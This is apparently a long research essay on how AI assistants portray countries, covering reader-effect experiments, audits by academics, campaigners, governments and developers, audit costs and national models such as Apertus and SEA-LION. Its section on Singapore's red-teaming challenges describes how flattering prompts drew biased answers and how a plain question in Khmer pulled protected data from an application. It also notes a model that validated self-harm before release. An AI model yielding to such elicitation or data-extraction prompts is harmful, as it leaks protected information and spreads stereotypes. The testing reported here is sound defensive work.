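Audits record what a model writes but not how it affects readers. Chad ranked last for intelligence in the Silicon Gaze audit, but that doesn't show that anyone thinks less of Chadians as a result. Surveys show fairly well how many people use assistants. There is less evidence about whether users notice a slant in the answers, and almost none about whether the answers still affect their view of a country weeks later.

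### How many people ask, and how many check

According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of survey respondents worldwide use AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Growth came mainly from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe. Use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% of respondents call AI their main source of news.

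These figures are a loose guide to how many people learn about other countries from an assistant. A lot of news is domestic, and somebody who asks a chatbot about Kyrgyz food isn't using it for news. General use is much higher. An earlier survey cited by the Reuters Institute found that weekly use of generative AI in six countries rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, but it's unclear how many of those people asked about places.

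Among people who use chatbots for news, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. In the 27 countries where the survey asked about links, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source. About 9% of people in those countries use chatbots for news, so a little under half of users click through this often. The share of all respondents was 1% in the UK, 3% in Spain, 4% in Argentina and 8% in South Korea, but these figures depend partly on how many people in each country use chatbots for news. Respondents may overstate how often they check the source.

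### Why users rarely notice a bias

Wijewickrema (2026), in *Myth, reality, or in between*, surveyed computing academics at universities in 98 countries about whether they saw geographical bias in ChatGPT. Of the 5,518 people the survey reached, 115 (2.1%) replied. The version they used most was the long-outdated ChatGPT 3.5. Nobody replied from Central Asia, the Caribbean, Central America, or West, North and Central Africa, so the survey misses many of the places that models have the least information about.

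The answers don't clearly support the paper's conclusion that most users don't perceive such biases. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the average was above the neutral 3 in 13 of the 14 regions with replies. One of the 14 questions was about ChatGPT's impact on scholars rather than bias, but that question alone can't explain these averages. Respondents disagreed that ChatGPT was offensive about places or biased about race or religion, but were somewhat concerned about stereotypes, accuracy and language. Many chose "neutral", possibly because they had never asked ChatGPT much about places.

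East Asia and South America had the highest averages (3.74 and 3.76), which Wijewickrema interprets as a more critical attitude, but none of the differences between regions was statistically significant. The East Asian respondents' answers about how often they used chatbots split exactly into thirds, so there may have been only three respondents from that region.

A larger survey would still have the problem that users normally see one answer and have nothing to compare it with. The French comedian who exposed Google's warning about Algerians had to repeat her search with another nationality. Wijewickrema also asked ChatGPT twice for each country's economic output and average rainfall. The two answers gave the same figure less than a quarter of the time, but someone who asked only once would have had no reason to doubt the number.

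The person asking also often lacks the knowledge to recognise a slant. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high and found official Chinese phrasing in some of both models' answers in Chinese, even on culture and travel. Readers who don't know China's political vocabulary could easily miss this phrasing. In English, it appeared in only one of DeepSeek's 1,200 answers and two of OpenAI's.

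People who recognize a stereotype may still not mind it. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), participants said they wanted diverse pictures but often preferred the familiar, stereotypical ones. That study was about images, but a description of Kyrgyzstan full of yurts may also seem right to a reader because it is familiar.

Users can also feel better informed than they are. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative Artificial Intelligence Transforms Destination Cultural Narratives*, surveyed 733 tourists and found that those who trusted generative AI and felt attached to it were less likely to feel stuck in an "information cocoon", a narrow range of information. This correlation between feelings doesn't show that the tourists saw a wider range, and the citation audit for Latin America found that models gave foreigners news from fewer outlets than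 search engines did.

### Experiments with travel advice

Tourism researchers have come closest to measuring how an assistant's answers affect readers, because they already study "destination image", or what people believe and feel about a place they might visit.

In *Role of tourist-chatbot interaction on visit intention in tourism*, 111 people chatted with ChatGPT for five to ten minutes about Batumi, a Georgian resort on the Black Sea. Those who found the chat more informative had a better image of Batumi and were more eager to visit, and a second study with 184 people found the same. These results don't show that ChatGPT improved anybody's opinion, because everybody had the same kind of chat, and people who already liked the sound of Batumi may have found the chat more informative for that reason.

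Random assignment avoids this problem. Baek, Kim and Kim (2025), in *AI-Generated Recommendations*, showed American adults screenshots of travel advice written in either figurative or literal language. To illustrate the difference, they contrast a beach with "white sand and blue water" with one that "caresses your feet". Participants then rated how much they wanted to visit the recommended places, from 1 to 7:

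| Destination | Apparent adviser | People in the experiment | Figurative | Literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caribbean | ChatGPT | 119 | 5.46 | 4.88 |
| South Island, New Zealand | ChatGPT | 204 | 5.26 | 4.93 |
| Seoul | ChatGPT | 259, with the row below | 5.14 | 4.63 |
| Seoul | Human travel agent | | 4.37 | 4.61 |

Dividing each difference by the spread of the ratings gives an effect size (*d*). For ChatGPT's advice, the effects were fairly small, with *d* about 0.4 for the Caribbean and Seoul and 0.24 for New Zealand, where the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.089). The human agent's style made no significant difference. Baek and colleagues suggest that people suspect a travel agent, but not ChatGPT, of trying to sell them something, though they didn't measure that suspicion.

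The experiments are good evidence that an assistant's style can affect how attractive a place seems, at least for a few minutes. They are weaker evidence about bias, because the researchers varied the style and not the kind of country described. Wanting to visit a place is also different from respecting its people. A vivid cliché about bustling markets could well make a reader more eager to visit while strengthening the idea that the country is backward.

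*When ChatGPT Gives Incorrect Answers* reports six experiments in which wrong information made people less inclined to visit a recommended place, especially when the error was prominent. This is only partly reassuring, because readers will rarely notice a false statement about a country they don't know.

### Experiments on opinions of a country or its people

The best template for testing opinions of a whole country is an experiment with videos. For *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a copy of the TikTok app and recruited over 8,500 Americans to use it for four minutes. They randomly assigned participants to see videos by pro-China influencers, videos from Chinese state media, or unrelated entertainment. Some groups could skip videos, as on the real app. Afterwards, participants rated China, its economy and its political system.

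Influencer videos made people more favourable to China, while state media made them less favourable. The researchers had expected both to help China's image, partly because an earlier experiment in 19 countries had found that the state broadcaster CGTN could shift attitudes to China. So even when an audit shows which way a text leans, readers may not move in that direction. An assistant may also change how readers react to state media. Someone who sees the CGTN logo can discount what follows, but an assistant that paraphrases a CGTN report may name the source only in a link that few people open.

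*GroupEnvoy* (2026), a much smaller study, used an AI agent to represent Chinese students in Japan in conversations with people there. Some participants said they held fewer stereotypes about the students afterwards, but only two reported a changed attitude to Chinese people in general, and one of those was in the control group. One participant said their preconceptions had "just softened a little" because they were talking to an AI and not a real person.

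There doesn't seem to be any experiment that measures whether an assistant's account of a country still affects a reader's opinion weeks later.

### What studies of persuasion can add

Researchers have measured how long the effects last after people talk with AI about other subjects. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation about British politics remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured a shift of 12.9 points on a 100-point scale straight after the conversation and 1.9 points five to ten months later.

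The same experiments suggest why assistants persuade. In the first comparison, assistants beat elite debaters by 4.6 points. Their advantage over debaters who had since been coached disappeared when the researchers limited the assistants to short messages written at human speed. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from supplying a lot of information quickly, as assistants also do when somebody asks about an unfamiliar country.

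The models in these conversations had instructions to change people's minds, unlike a model answering a question about food in Kyrgyzstan. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) is more relevant here. Participants wrote a post about whether social media is good for society, with help from a model that had a hidden slant. Those whose model was critical of social media were more likely to say afterwards that social media is bad for society (*d* = 0.19). A slant can therefore affect people who only wanted help with a text, though the effect was small and the researchers measured it immediately.

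People's opinion of a group may also be harder to change than their willingness to help it. Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026), in *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, ran three experiments with 1,358 people in Britain and Kenya. In the first British experiment, role-playing a refugee raised support for helping refugees by 9.7 points more than a neutral chat did. A conversation that corrected false beliefs raised it by only 1.1 points, which could be chance. In Kenya, the corrections raised support by 6.9 points. The effects were weaker in the second British experiment, which followed people for two weeks.

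General perceptions of refugees, such as whether they are a threat, did not change significantly in either country, and Bashardoust and colleagues describe these perceptions as stable. But the British estimate for the role play was a gain of 3.9 points, with a margin of error of nearly 5 either way, so a moderate improvement is still possible. People also already have firm opinions about refugees, which they may not have about Kyrgyzstan. An assistant might more easily create an impression of an unfamiliar country than change an established one, but none of these studies tested that.

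Knowing where a model comes from may not do much to protect people from being persuaded by it. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 American adults debate with GPT-4o, introduced as either an American or a Chinese chatbot. Participants trusted the "Chinese" model's intentions less beforehand, but it changed their minds about as much as the "American" one did. The topics were government surveillance and whether social media makes people stupid, so a label might still matter when a Chinese model describes China.

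### The missing experiment

Researchers could use existing methods to test how assistants' answers shape readers' impressions of a country. They would choose a country that most participants know little about, such as Kyrgyzstan, and use real assistants' answers to prepare two accurate accounts of equal length. One might be about yurts and fermented mare's milk, and the other about work, study and eating out in Bishkek.

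Participants would first rate several countries, so that they couldn't easily guess which one the study was about, and could answer "don't know". The researchers would then randomly assign them to read one of the accounts or a text about somewhere else. Without that third group, the researchers couldn't tell which account had changed people's opinions. Everyone would rate the countries again right after reading and about a month later. The ratings should cover safety, warmth, competence and the wish to visit, because a text could raise one and lower another.

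Such an experiment would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level:

people per group ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

Detecting an immediate effect of *d* = 0.2, about the size found in the co-writing study, would take about 390 people per group. If 40% of the effect remained after a month, *d* would be 0.08 and each group would need about 2,450. Adjusting for the first rating would reduce that to about 1,250, if ratings a month apart had a correlation of 0.7. If a quarter of participants dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit about 1,670 per group, or 5,000 in all. That would be expensive, but many more people took part in the TikTok experiment.

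Reading answers once is also very different from using an assistant for years. *Talk2AI* (2026) had people discuss the same topic with a model in four weekly sessions, and researchers could use the same design with a country as the topic. They could also let some participants ask their own questions, which would be closer to normal use but would make the answers harder to compare.

Debriefing would be more awkward than in the TikTok study, where participants saw other viewpoints as soon as they finished. Here the researchers would have to wait until the last rating, so some participants would have a one-sided picture of Kyrgyzstan for a month. That seems acceptable if everything they read is true, but an account that warns people about a nationality would be harder to justify.

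## Who audits, with what access and what effect

Anyone can question a language model through a paid API account, or a chat product through a free one. Outsiders usually can't see a commercial model's training data, the details of its post-training or what its users ask. Within these limits, auditors choose which places and faults to test, and the choice often depends on who pays them and what they want to change.

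### Universities, campaigners, journalists and companies

The University of Oxford's John Fell Fund provided the initial funding for the Silicon Gaze audit. The researchers needed only an API account from OpenAI, so they could ask which country has smellier people without the company's approval. Academics have little money at stake in such a result, but shocking rankings get more press coverage, which gives them an incentive to ask shocking questions.

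Many academic audits are much smaller. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) covered South Korea, China, Japan and the United States. One of its two phases used only four core questions, expanded to 16 through translation and rewording. The researchers wrote the questions by hand, which they say ensured quality but limited the scale.

The Media and Journalism Research Center, which publishes the AI Information Map, takes no government money and asks readers to pay for its work. It tests publicly available products, and it chose its first ten countries to vary in language, media structure and risk of media capture. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch used open-weight models. Groups like these often want new rules for AI or more support for the press, so they have a reason to look for faults. The center publishes its questions and coding rules so sceptics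 can repeat the test.

Newsrooms usually test the tools their readers use. A journalist at Next typed the same sentence about different nationalities into three assistants. That costs almost nothing, but it produces too few answers to measure how often a fault occurs. NPR ran a larger test with the ratings company NewsGuard, and the testing company Giskard did most of the work on *StereoTales*. Poor results for chatbots are good advertising for both companies, so their methods deserve a closer look. *StereoTales* did at least let members of the public decide what was harmful.

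The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* notes that Meta funds the Oversight Board, and one of the ten models in the Board's study was Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick. The Board doesn't seem to have spared Llama, reporting that it refused to criticize restrictive governments far more often than permissive ones. The Board's interest in working with other AI companies may matter more. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, the Board has suggested that its expertise could benefit AI companies, but none besides Meta has publicly shown interest. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who worked on the study, calls for continuous oversight by independent experts, which is roughly what the Board offers. But the study used ordinary commercial APIs and published all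 its prompts, so a company that doubts the result can rerun it.

### Singapore's tests with local experts

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is a government agency that regulates and promotes the technology industry. In late 2024 it ran a red-teaming exercise, in which people look for prompts that make a model misbehave. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, tested four models in English and a regional language. Another 308 people took part online a month later.

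Before the exercise, each country's group of experts chose which portrayals to test by naming its three main concerns about bias. Geography was one of these concerns for China, Indonesia, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam, so those groups could look for stereotypes about cities and provinces that a foreign researcher might not know.

The 54 experts submitted 2,209 answers as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them. Although the experts were told to write like ordinary users, 86% of the accepted cases took only one prompt. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, were particularly effective at eliciting biased answers.

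These totals don't measure how often the models are biased, because participants scored points for finding failures and the count covers only the answers they submitted. Regional languages accounted for 69% of the accepted cases. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but notes that how well participants knew the languages also affected the figure.

The developers agreed to the tests, and few outside auditors can get such agreement. AI Singapore made SEA-LION, one of the four models, and was also the local partner that helped to find Singapore's experts. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which should have limited any favouritism.

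A second exercise in 2026 had over 80 participants from 14 countries. This time they tried to make AI applications leak protected data, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). One participant needed over an hour and 58 techniques to extract the data in English, while a simple question in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, worked immediately. The full report also found the weaknesses more pronounced in regional languages, according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*. Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and the Philippines joined only for this second exercise, so their experts did not take part in the one on stereotypes.

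### American tests of Chinese models

The US government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of its standards institute, NIST. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, the center is to evaluate advanced Chinese models and look for foreign influence. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did.

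A later CAISI test measured the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agreed with. For Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the share was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and even lower in Spanish and Arabic, so an audit only in English would have missed most of this agreement.

CAISI has a stake in these results. Its duties include representing American interests abroad and ensuring American dominance of international standards. When it published the DeepSeek evaluation, the Commerce Secretary said it was clear that "American AI dominates". The findings about DeepSeek are still credible, since university researchers have also found DeepSeek's answers unusually favourable to China. The stake matters more for what CAISI chose to measure. It counted Chinese Communist Party talking points in the answers of both Chinese and American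 models, but published no similar count of US government talking points.

CAISI downloads the Chinese models and runs them on its own cloud servers, but accesses American ones through cloud APIs. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that a Chinese company's own API might give different results. Testing a downloaded model shows what the model itself has learned, but would miss any filter the company adds to its app.

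Some accounts of these tests claim more than CAISI published. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, counts five CAISI reports on Chinese models and describes them as finding "deep ideological alignment" with the party, but only the two from 2025 include a test of this. The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost, the one of GLM-5.2 adds security and safeguards, and the assessment of Kimi K3, conducted jointly with the UK, covers only cyberattacks. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* goes further, stating that CAISI found the alignment deepening with every new Chinese model. But Kimi K2 Thinking's alignment score was about the same as an older DeepSeek model's in Chinese and lower in English.

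### What developers test

Developers can test a model before release, look at its training data and sample real conversations, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics in five versions each, from charged liberal to charged conservative. Many of the topics come from the platforms of the main American parties, and the detailed evaluation was in American English. OpenAI reports that early results show similar kinds of bias in other regions, but gives no figures for those regions. The test left out web search, so it can't detect dependence on foreign sources.

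OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, which no outsider could do, and estimated that less than 0.01% of answers show signs of political bias. That percentage is of all answers, most of which presumably have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of answers were political, up to 1% of those could be biased.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on tests run before release, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Its section on bias covers elections, BBQ, and 1,350 pairs of prompts that present opposing political views. BBQ includes questions about nationality, but it was designed around stereotypes common in the United States, and the card reports only overall scores. The card also lists two multilingual tests, but they measure whether the model picks the right answers, not how it describes people.

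Neither OpenAI's document nor Anthropic's includes a test of how models portray countries or cultures. Both companies use their own models as graders, GPT-5 at OpenAI and Claude at Anthropic. Anthropic has published its political test, first described in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), so an outsider could repeat it with a different grader. An outsider could also adapt it to countries fairly easily, for example by pairing a prompt that takes a Kyrgyz view of a border dispute with one that takes a Tajik view.

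### What the EU can inspect

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can demand a company's documentation. If that isn't enough to judge whether the company complies, it can test the model through an API or by other technical means, including access to the source code. It can also investigate systemic risks in the most powerful models, and fine companies that break the rules.

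Two provisions of the Act come close to requiring models to portray countries fairly, though it has no such rule. Companies must generally document where their training data came from and, where applicable, how they looked for bias in it. The Commission could therefore ask how much Estonian or Maltese text a model had learned from, while outside auditors can only guess.

The other provision is the definition of systemic risk, which includes foreseeable harm to fundamental rights or to society that can spread at scale. An assistant's warnings to millions of Europeans about Algerians might qualify, but a low ranking for Chad's musicians almost certainly would not. The definition also requires a significant impact on the EU market, so it would be hard to apply to a distortion that harmed only people in Kyrgyzstan.

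Companies are likely to concentrate on the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice names: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's card has long sections on the first three and a shorter test of manipulation.

In July, the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy against companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions, according to Calvert (2026) in *Chilling Political Dissent*. The policy might cover a deliberate slant about a country, but probably not one that a model picked up from uneven training text.

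### The places auditors leave out

Nearly all countries appear in at least one audit, because a researcher can put 197 names into the same English question. But most small places have no test in their own language with questions written by people who live there. Some are missing even from the big English lists. For example, Silicon Gaze left out Greenland because it covered only UN members and four other places.

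Auditors often choose places that already get attention, and China probably gets the most. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* describes a 2026 study that put 145 politically sensitive questions to nine models, as well as several other studies on censorship and propaganda. Test methods also suit some places better than others. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), an audit of bias in a Nepali context, reports that scholars consider existing methods overwhelmingly designed for Western cultures and high-resource languages.

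Practical rules can exclude the places with the weakest coverage. In the 2024 exercise, IMDA gave each country only models that supported its language to some extent. That was sensible for a half-day test, but it would have excluded any language that no model supported. Neither of Singapore's exercises included a Pacific island state or a Central Asian country.

A country with a small population can still audit models. Estonia has about 1.3 million people, and its language institute ranks models on their resistance to Russian propaganda. According to Just Security, its foreign intelligence service has also found that DeepSeek-R1 distorts facts about the Baltic states. Estonia has public bodies that can do this work and a security reason to pay for it. A place that models wrongly describe as a beach resort, with no security threat involved, may have neither.

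### What an audit would cost a small region

Suppose Greenlanders wanted to know how assistants describe Greenland. Local people write 200 questions in Greenlandic and translate them into Danish. A team asks four products each question five times in each language, which gives 200 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 8,000 answers. If the products' terms forbid automated questioning, someone has to paste in every question by hand, which takes about 133 hours at a minute each but doesn't require a native speaker.

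Grading does. Two people should mark each answer independently, since they may disagree about whether a description is a stereotype. At three minutes per answer, marking all 8,000 would take 800 hours. The team could instead mark one randomly chosen repeat of each question for every product and language, or 1,600 answers. The times below are rough assumptions:

| Work for native speakers | Calculation | Hours |
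|---|---|---|
| Writing the questions | 200 × 30 minutes | 100 |
| Translating and checking them | 200 × 15 minutes | 50 |
| Marking the sample | 1,600 × 2 people × 3 minutes | 160 |
| Settling disagreements on 10% of answers | 160 × 2 people × 5 minutes | 27 |
| Total | | 337 |

That is about nine weeks of full-time work for one person, or less than five weeks for two people. Each product's score in each language would have a margin of error of up to 7 percentage points. Marking more repeats would narrow this only slightly, because the margin depends mainly on the number of different questions. The unmarked repeats would still be useful for checking whether a product changes its answer.

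Grading answers with software would still require a lot of human work. The Oversight Board had a language model sort its 13,524 answers, but people first labelled 1,090 examples to develop the method and another 390 to test it. Those 1,480 answers are nearly as many as the 1,600 in the Greenlandic sample. The Board's task was also easy to automate, because most refusals are short and explicit and all the answers were in English. A model that writes poor Greenlandic would probably also be unreliable at judging Greenlandic text.

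A government or a university can afford a few hundred hours of work, but finding the people may be harder than paying them. IMDA, which has far more money, called human testing and annotation "very resource-intensive" and is looking for ways to automate them. Small places could also share the work by agreeing on a common set of questions and adding their own. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a joint exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom to improve testing in different languages, which could help small places develop common methods.

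### Do audits change models?

No developer appears to have publicly attributed a change in a model to an outside audit of how models portray countries. OpenAI dismissed the Silicon Gaze audit as unrepresentative. When the Associated Press asked several AI companies about the Oversight Board's study, none replied immediately, according to Tang. An OECD incident database lists the study under *AI Chatbots Amplify Government Censorship, Restricting Global Free Expression*, but an AI wrote the entry, and a listing doesn't oblige companies to act.

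The closest thing to a documented correction came after a comedian's video about Google's search summaries, and the evidence covers only the searches that caused the scandal. Bad publicity may prompt corrections faster than a careful audit, but it may also encourage a company to fix only the examples people have shared.

Recommendations seem to have more effect when a company has to respond to them. Meta has to respond to the Oversight Board's policy recommendations about its social networks, and *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) counts 326 responses. In 2024, for example, Meta began telling users when it had removed their posts at a government's request, as the Board had recommended. The Board can't require a response from the companies whose models it tested.

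Developers' own tests can quickly lead to changes. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the model sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping. The company added instructions to its chat product, which partly solved the problem. A developer that found its model warning users about particular nationalities could do the same, though the instructions wouldn't protect people who use the model through the API.

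A model's score may improve after an audit for reasons unrelated to the audit's criticism. Companies often replace their models, and a new one may do better because it learned from more text or because it learned the published questions. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, but it was about eight months behind on CAISI's tests, some of which are secret. An auditor could guard against models learning the questions by publishing half of them and keeping the rest for the next round.

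Results also go out of date quickly because models are replaced so often. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which led the Estonian ranking, in June 2026 and followed it with Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Developers can also change a model without renaming it. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, and China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cites data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai showing that the new version was the most strictly controlled DeepSeek had released. An audit of "DeepSeek-R1" that gives neither a version nor a date could refer to either version.

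Greenland's team would therefore have to repeat its audit, perhaps every year. With the questions already written, a second round would take about 187 hours of native speakers' time, plus any time they spent replacing questions that had become public or out of date.

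## National models and whether they portray their countries better

A government that dislikes how foreign assistants describe its country can pay for a model of its own. A national model, often called a sovereign model, is a language model meant to serve a particular country or group of countries. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found no agreed definition of the term but a widespread assumption that homegrown models understand local language and culture best.

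### Four aims under one word

Some governments mainly want control of computing, so that a foreign company or state can't cut off the service. Gordon (2026), in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*, puts this aim first. Others want to protect data. According to the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS, 2026), the canton of Ticino translates sensitive documents with Apertus, Switzerland's national model, to avoid relying on commercial providers.

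Language quality is a separate aim. *Portugal Launches ‘Amália,’ an Open-Source AI Model Built for European Portuguese* (Jungco, 2026) describes a model for a variety of Portuguese that assistants can easily neglect. In *StereoTales*, for example, stories in Portuguese were most often tied to Latin America. A government may also want a model that reflects national culture or political values.

Only language quality and viewpoint directly affect how a model portrays a country. Running a foreign model on servers in Bern would give Switzerland more control and keep its data in the country, but it wouldn't change how the model describes Switzerland.

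The aims can also conflict, since respecting the rights of data owners can slightly reduce the knowledge that a national model is supposed to have. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Swiss team kept only post-training data with licences that allow reuse. In a trial with an unfinished version of their smaller model, this filter lowered the score on CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge, from 71.7% to 67.8%, and the score on a test about Switzerland from 59.0% to 57.9%.

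### Three ways to build one

Developers can pretrain a model from scratch, or take a finished foreign model and continue its pretraining with more text, much of it in local languages. The cheapest method is to take a foreign model and add only post-training in the local languages.

A common rule of thumb gives a rough idea of the difference in cost:

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training it on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Singapore's SEA-LION project continued the pretraining of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 200 billion tokens, according to *SEA-LION*, its builders' paper on version 3. That took about 10²² operations, roughly 1/650 as many as for Apertus, mostly because it used much less text.

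A model trained from scratch doesn't build on a foreign model, but it can still learn from foreign text. About 40% of Apertus's pretraining data is in languages other than English, and most of the rest is English text from the public web. Chae and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which even models trained only on Arabic showed Western biases. Foreign models can also influence post-training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used a scoring model derived from Meta's Llama to rank Apertus's answers to ordinary questions.

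Continued pretraining preserves more of how the original model portrays countries. SEA-LION's continued pretraining used 200 billion tokens, about 1.3% of the amount used to train Apertus. The new text can still have a large effect on subjects it covers well, partly because it comes late in training. But if it hardly mentions Kyrgyzstan, the model will probably still describe the country much as it did before.

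When builders only post-train an existing model, nearly all of its knowledge comes from the original developer's data. They can teach it to write more natural Thai or to decline insulting comparisons, but they would struggle to add thousands of missing facts about Thai villages this way. For example, the Indian company Sarvam AI made Sarvam-M, released in 2025, by post-training a model from the French company Mistral.

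### Switzerland's Apertus

The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released the language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in September 2025, in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. CSCS granted the project time on its Alps supercomputer, according to *Apertus* (2025), an earlier version of the builders' paper. Anyone can inspect the model's training data and code, which is unusual for a model of this size.

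The builders trained the model on text in 1,811 languages, but this count is a poor guide to how well it handles each one. In the web collection that supplied most of the non-English text, 40 of the languages account for 97.6% of the documents, and Kyrgyz is not one of them.

The builders' own tests of cultural knowledge had mixed results. The larger Apertus averaged 61.5, behind Llama 3.3 70B (69.6), Google's Gemma 3 27B (67.7) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B (66.8). The smaller Apertus averaged 58.6, about level with Llama 3.1 8B (58.2) and behind Qwen3-8B (60.4). Apertus did better than other models whose training data is fully open, but the comparison left out commercial models such as GPT and Claude. Only one of the four tests behind these averages is about Switzerland, so a model could know the country well and still have a mediocre average.

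The Swiss test, SwitzerlandQA, has 9,167 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages, with at least 200 on each of the country's 26 cantons. The questions come from naturalisation exams and other official material. Where there weren't enough, GPT-4o wrote more in English from official sources. The test therefore measures how well a model knows what Swiss authorities think residents should know. It doesn't measure whether a model stereotypes the Swiss, for example as bankers and cheesemakers. Its machine-translated Romansh questions may also contain errors.

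Apertus has a clearer advantage in Romansh, one of Switzerland's four national languages, which has six written varieties. The larger Apertus model translated between Romansh and German better than Llama 3.3 70B, judged by how closely the translations matched human ones. This is a good example of what a national project can add, since the team put about 46,000 Romansh examples, mostly dictionary entries, into the post-training data.

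The team also tried to give Apertus a Swiss viewpoint on controversial subjects. It wrote a charter of 11 principles inspired by Swiss values such as neutrality, federalism and consensus. Then it had Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rate possible answers from 1 to 9 by how well they followed the charter, and trained Apertus to prefer the higher-rated ones. The instructions that come with Apertus, as listed in LM Studio's *Apertus 2509*, also tell it to emphasise consensus-building and federalist principles.

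To check whether the Swiss agreed with the charter, the team surveyed 163 residents, about 88% of whom passed an attention check. On average across the principles, 97% of those who took a side agreed. But many of the principles, such as giving clear and accurate answers or preventing harm, would probably be popular anywhere, and the team surveyed nobody outside Switzerland. Respondents ranked the principle on collective decision-making, perhaps the most distinctively Swiss, among the three least important. The survey measured approval of the charter and did not test whether Apertus's answers had become more Swiss.

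Version 1.5 of Apertus came out on 24 July 2026. It can process images and audio and is better at reasoning and following instructions. Swiss AI made it by pretraining the old model further, on 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller size and 2 trillion for the larger. The model card, Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, lists three tests of cultural knowledge but leaves the scores for a later technical report. Version 2.0 is due in 2027, according to *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype* (Ibrahim, 2026).

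### Singapore's SEA-LION

SEA-LION is a family of models for Southeast Asia from AI Singapore, a national research programme. Version 3 covered 11 languages, including Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Tamil. The project now builds on four foreign models, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus, according to GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*. Using several protects Singapore if one supplier withdraws its model, but each version inherits its base model's outlook.

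The project uses both of the cheaper methods. For version 4, AI Singapore continued pretraining Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 but only post-trained the smaller Apertus. Version 4.5, announced in May 2026, is based on newer Qwen and Gemma models (Montalan, 2026). The team improved these by distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's answers. Imitation can make a model more fluent, but it may also pass on the stronger model's tendencies, including its stereotypes.

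SEA-LION has done well on SEA-HELM, a broad set of tests for Southeast Asian languages. The Gemma-based version 4 came first in Tamil and Filipino and fourth of 55 models overall, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. The Qwen-based version came first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Singapore taps Alibaba Cloud to power Sea-Lion model*.

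AI Singapore runs SEA-HELM itself, and Google and Alibaba benefit when models built on theirs do well, so an outside test would be more convincing. These rankings also don't separate AI Singapore's contribution from the strength of the original models. Comparing each SEA-LION model with the model it was built on would isolate that contribution. A high overall rank in a broad test is weak evidence of how a model portrays Cambodians or Filipinos.

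### India, the Gulf and Latin America

India's government supports several national models through its IndiaAI Mission. The newest, Chariot-1 from Chariot Artificial Intelligence, launched on 26 November 2026 (IANS, *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026). Sarvam AI is also part of the programme. In Latin America, Chile's national AI centre coordinates Latam-GPT, which adds text from across the region to a Llama model.

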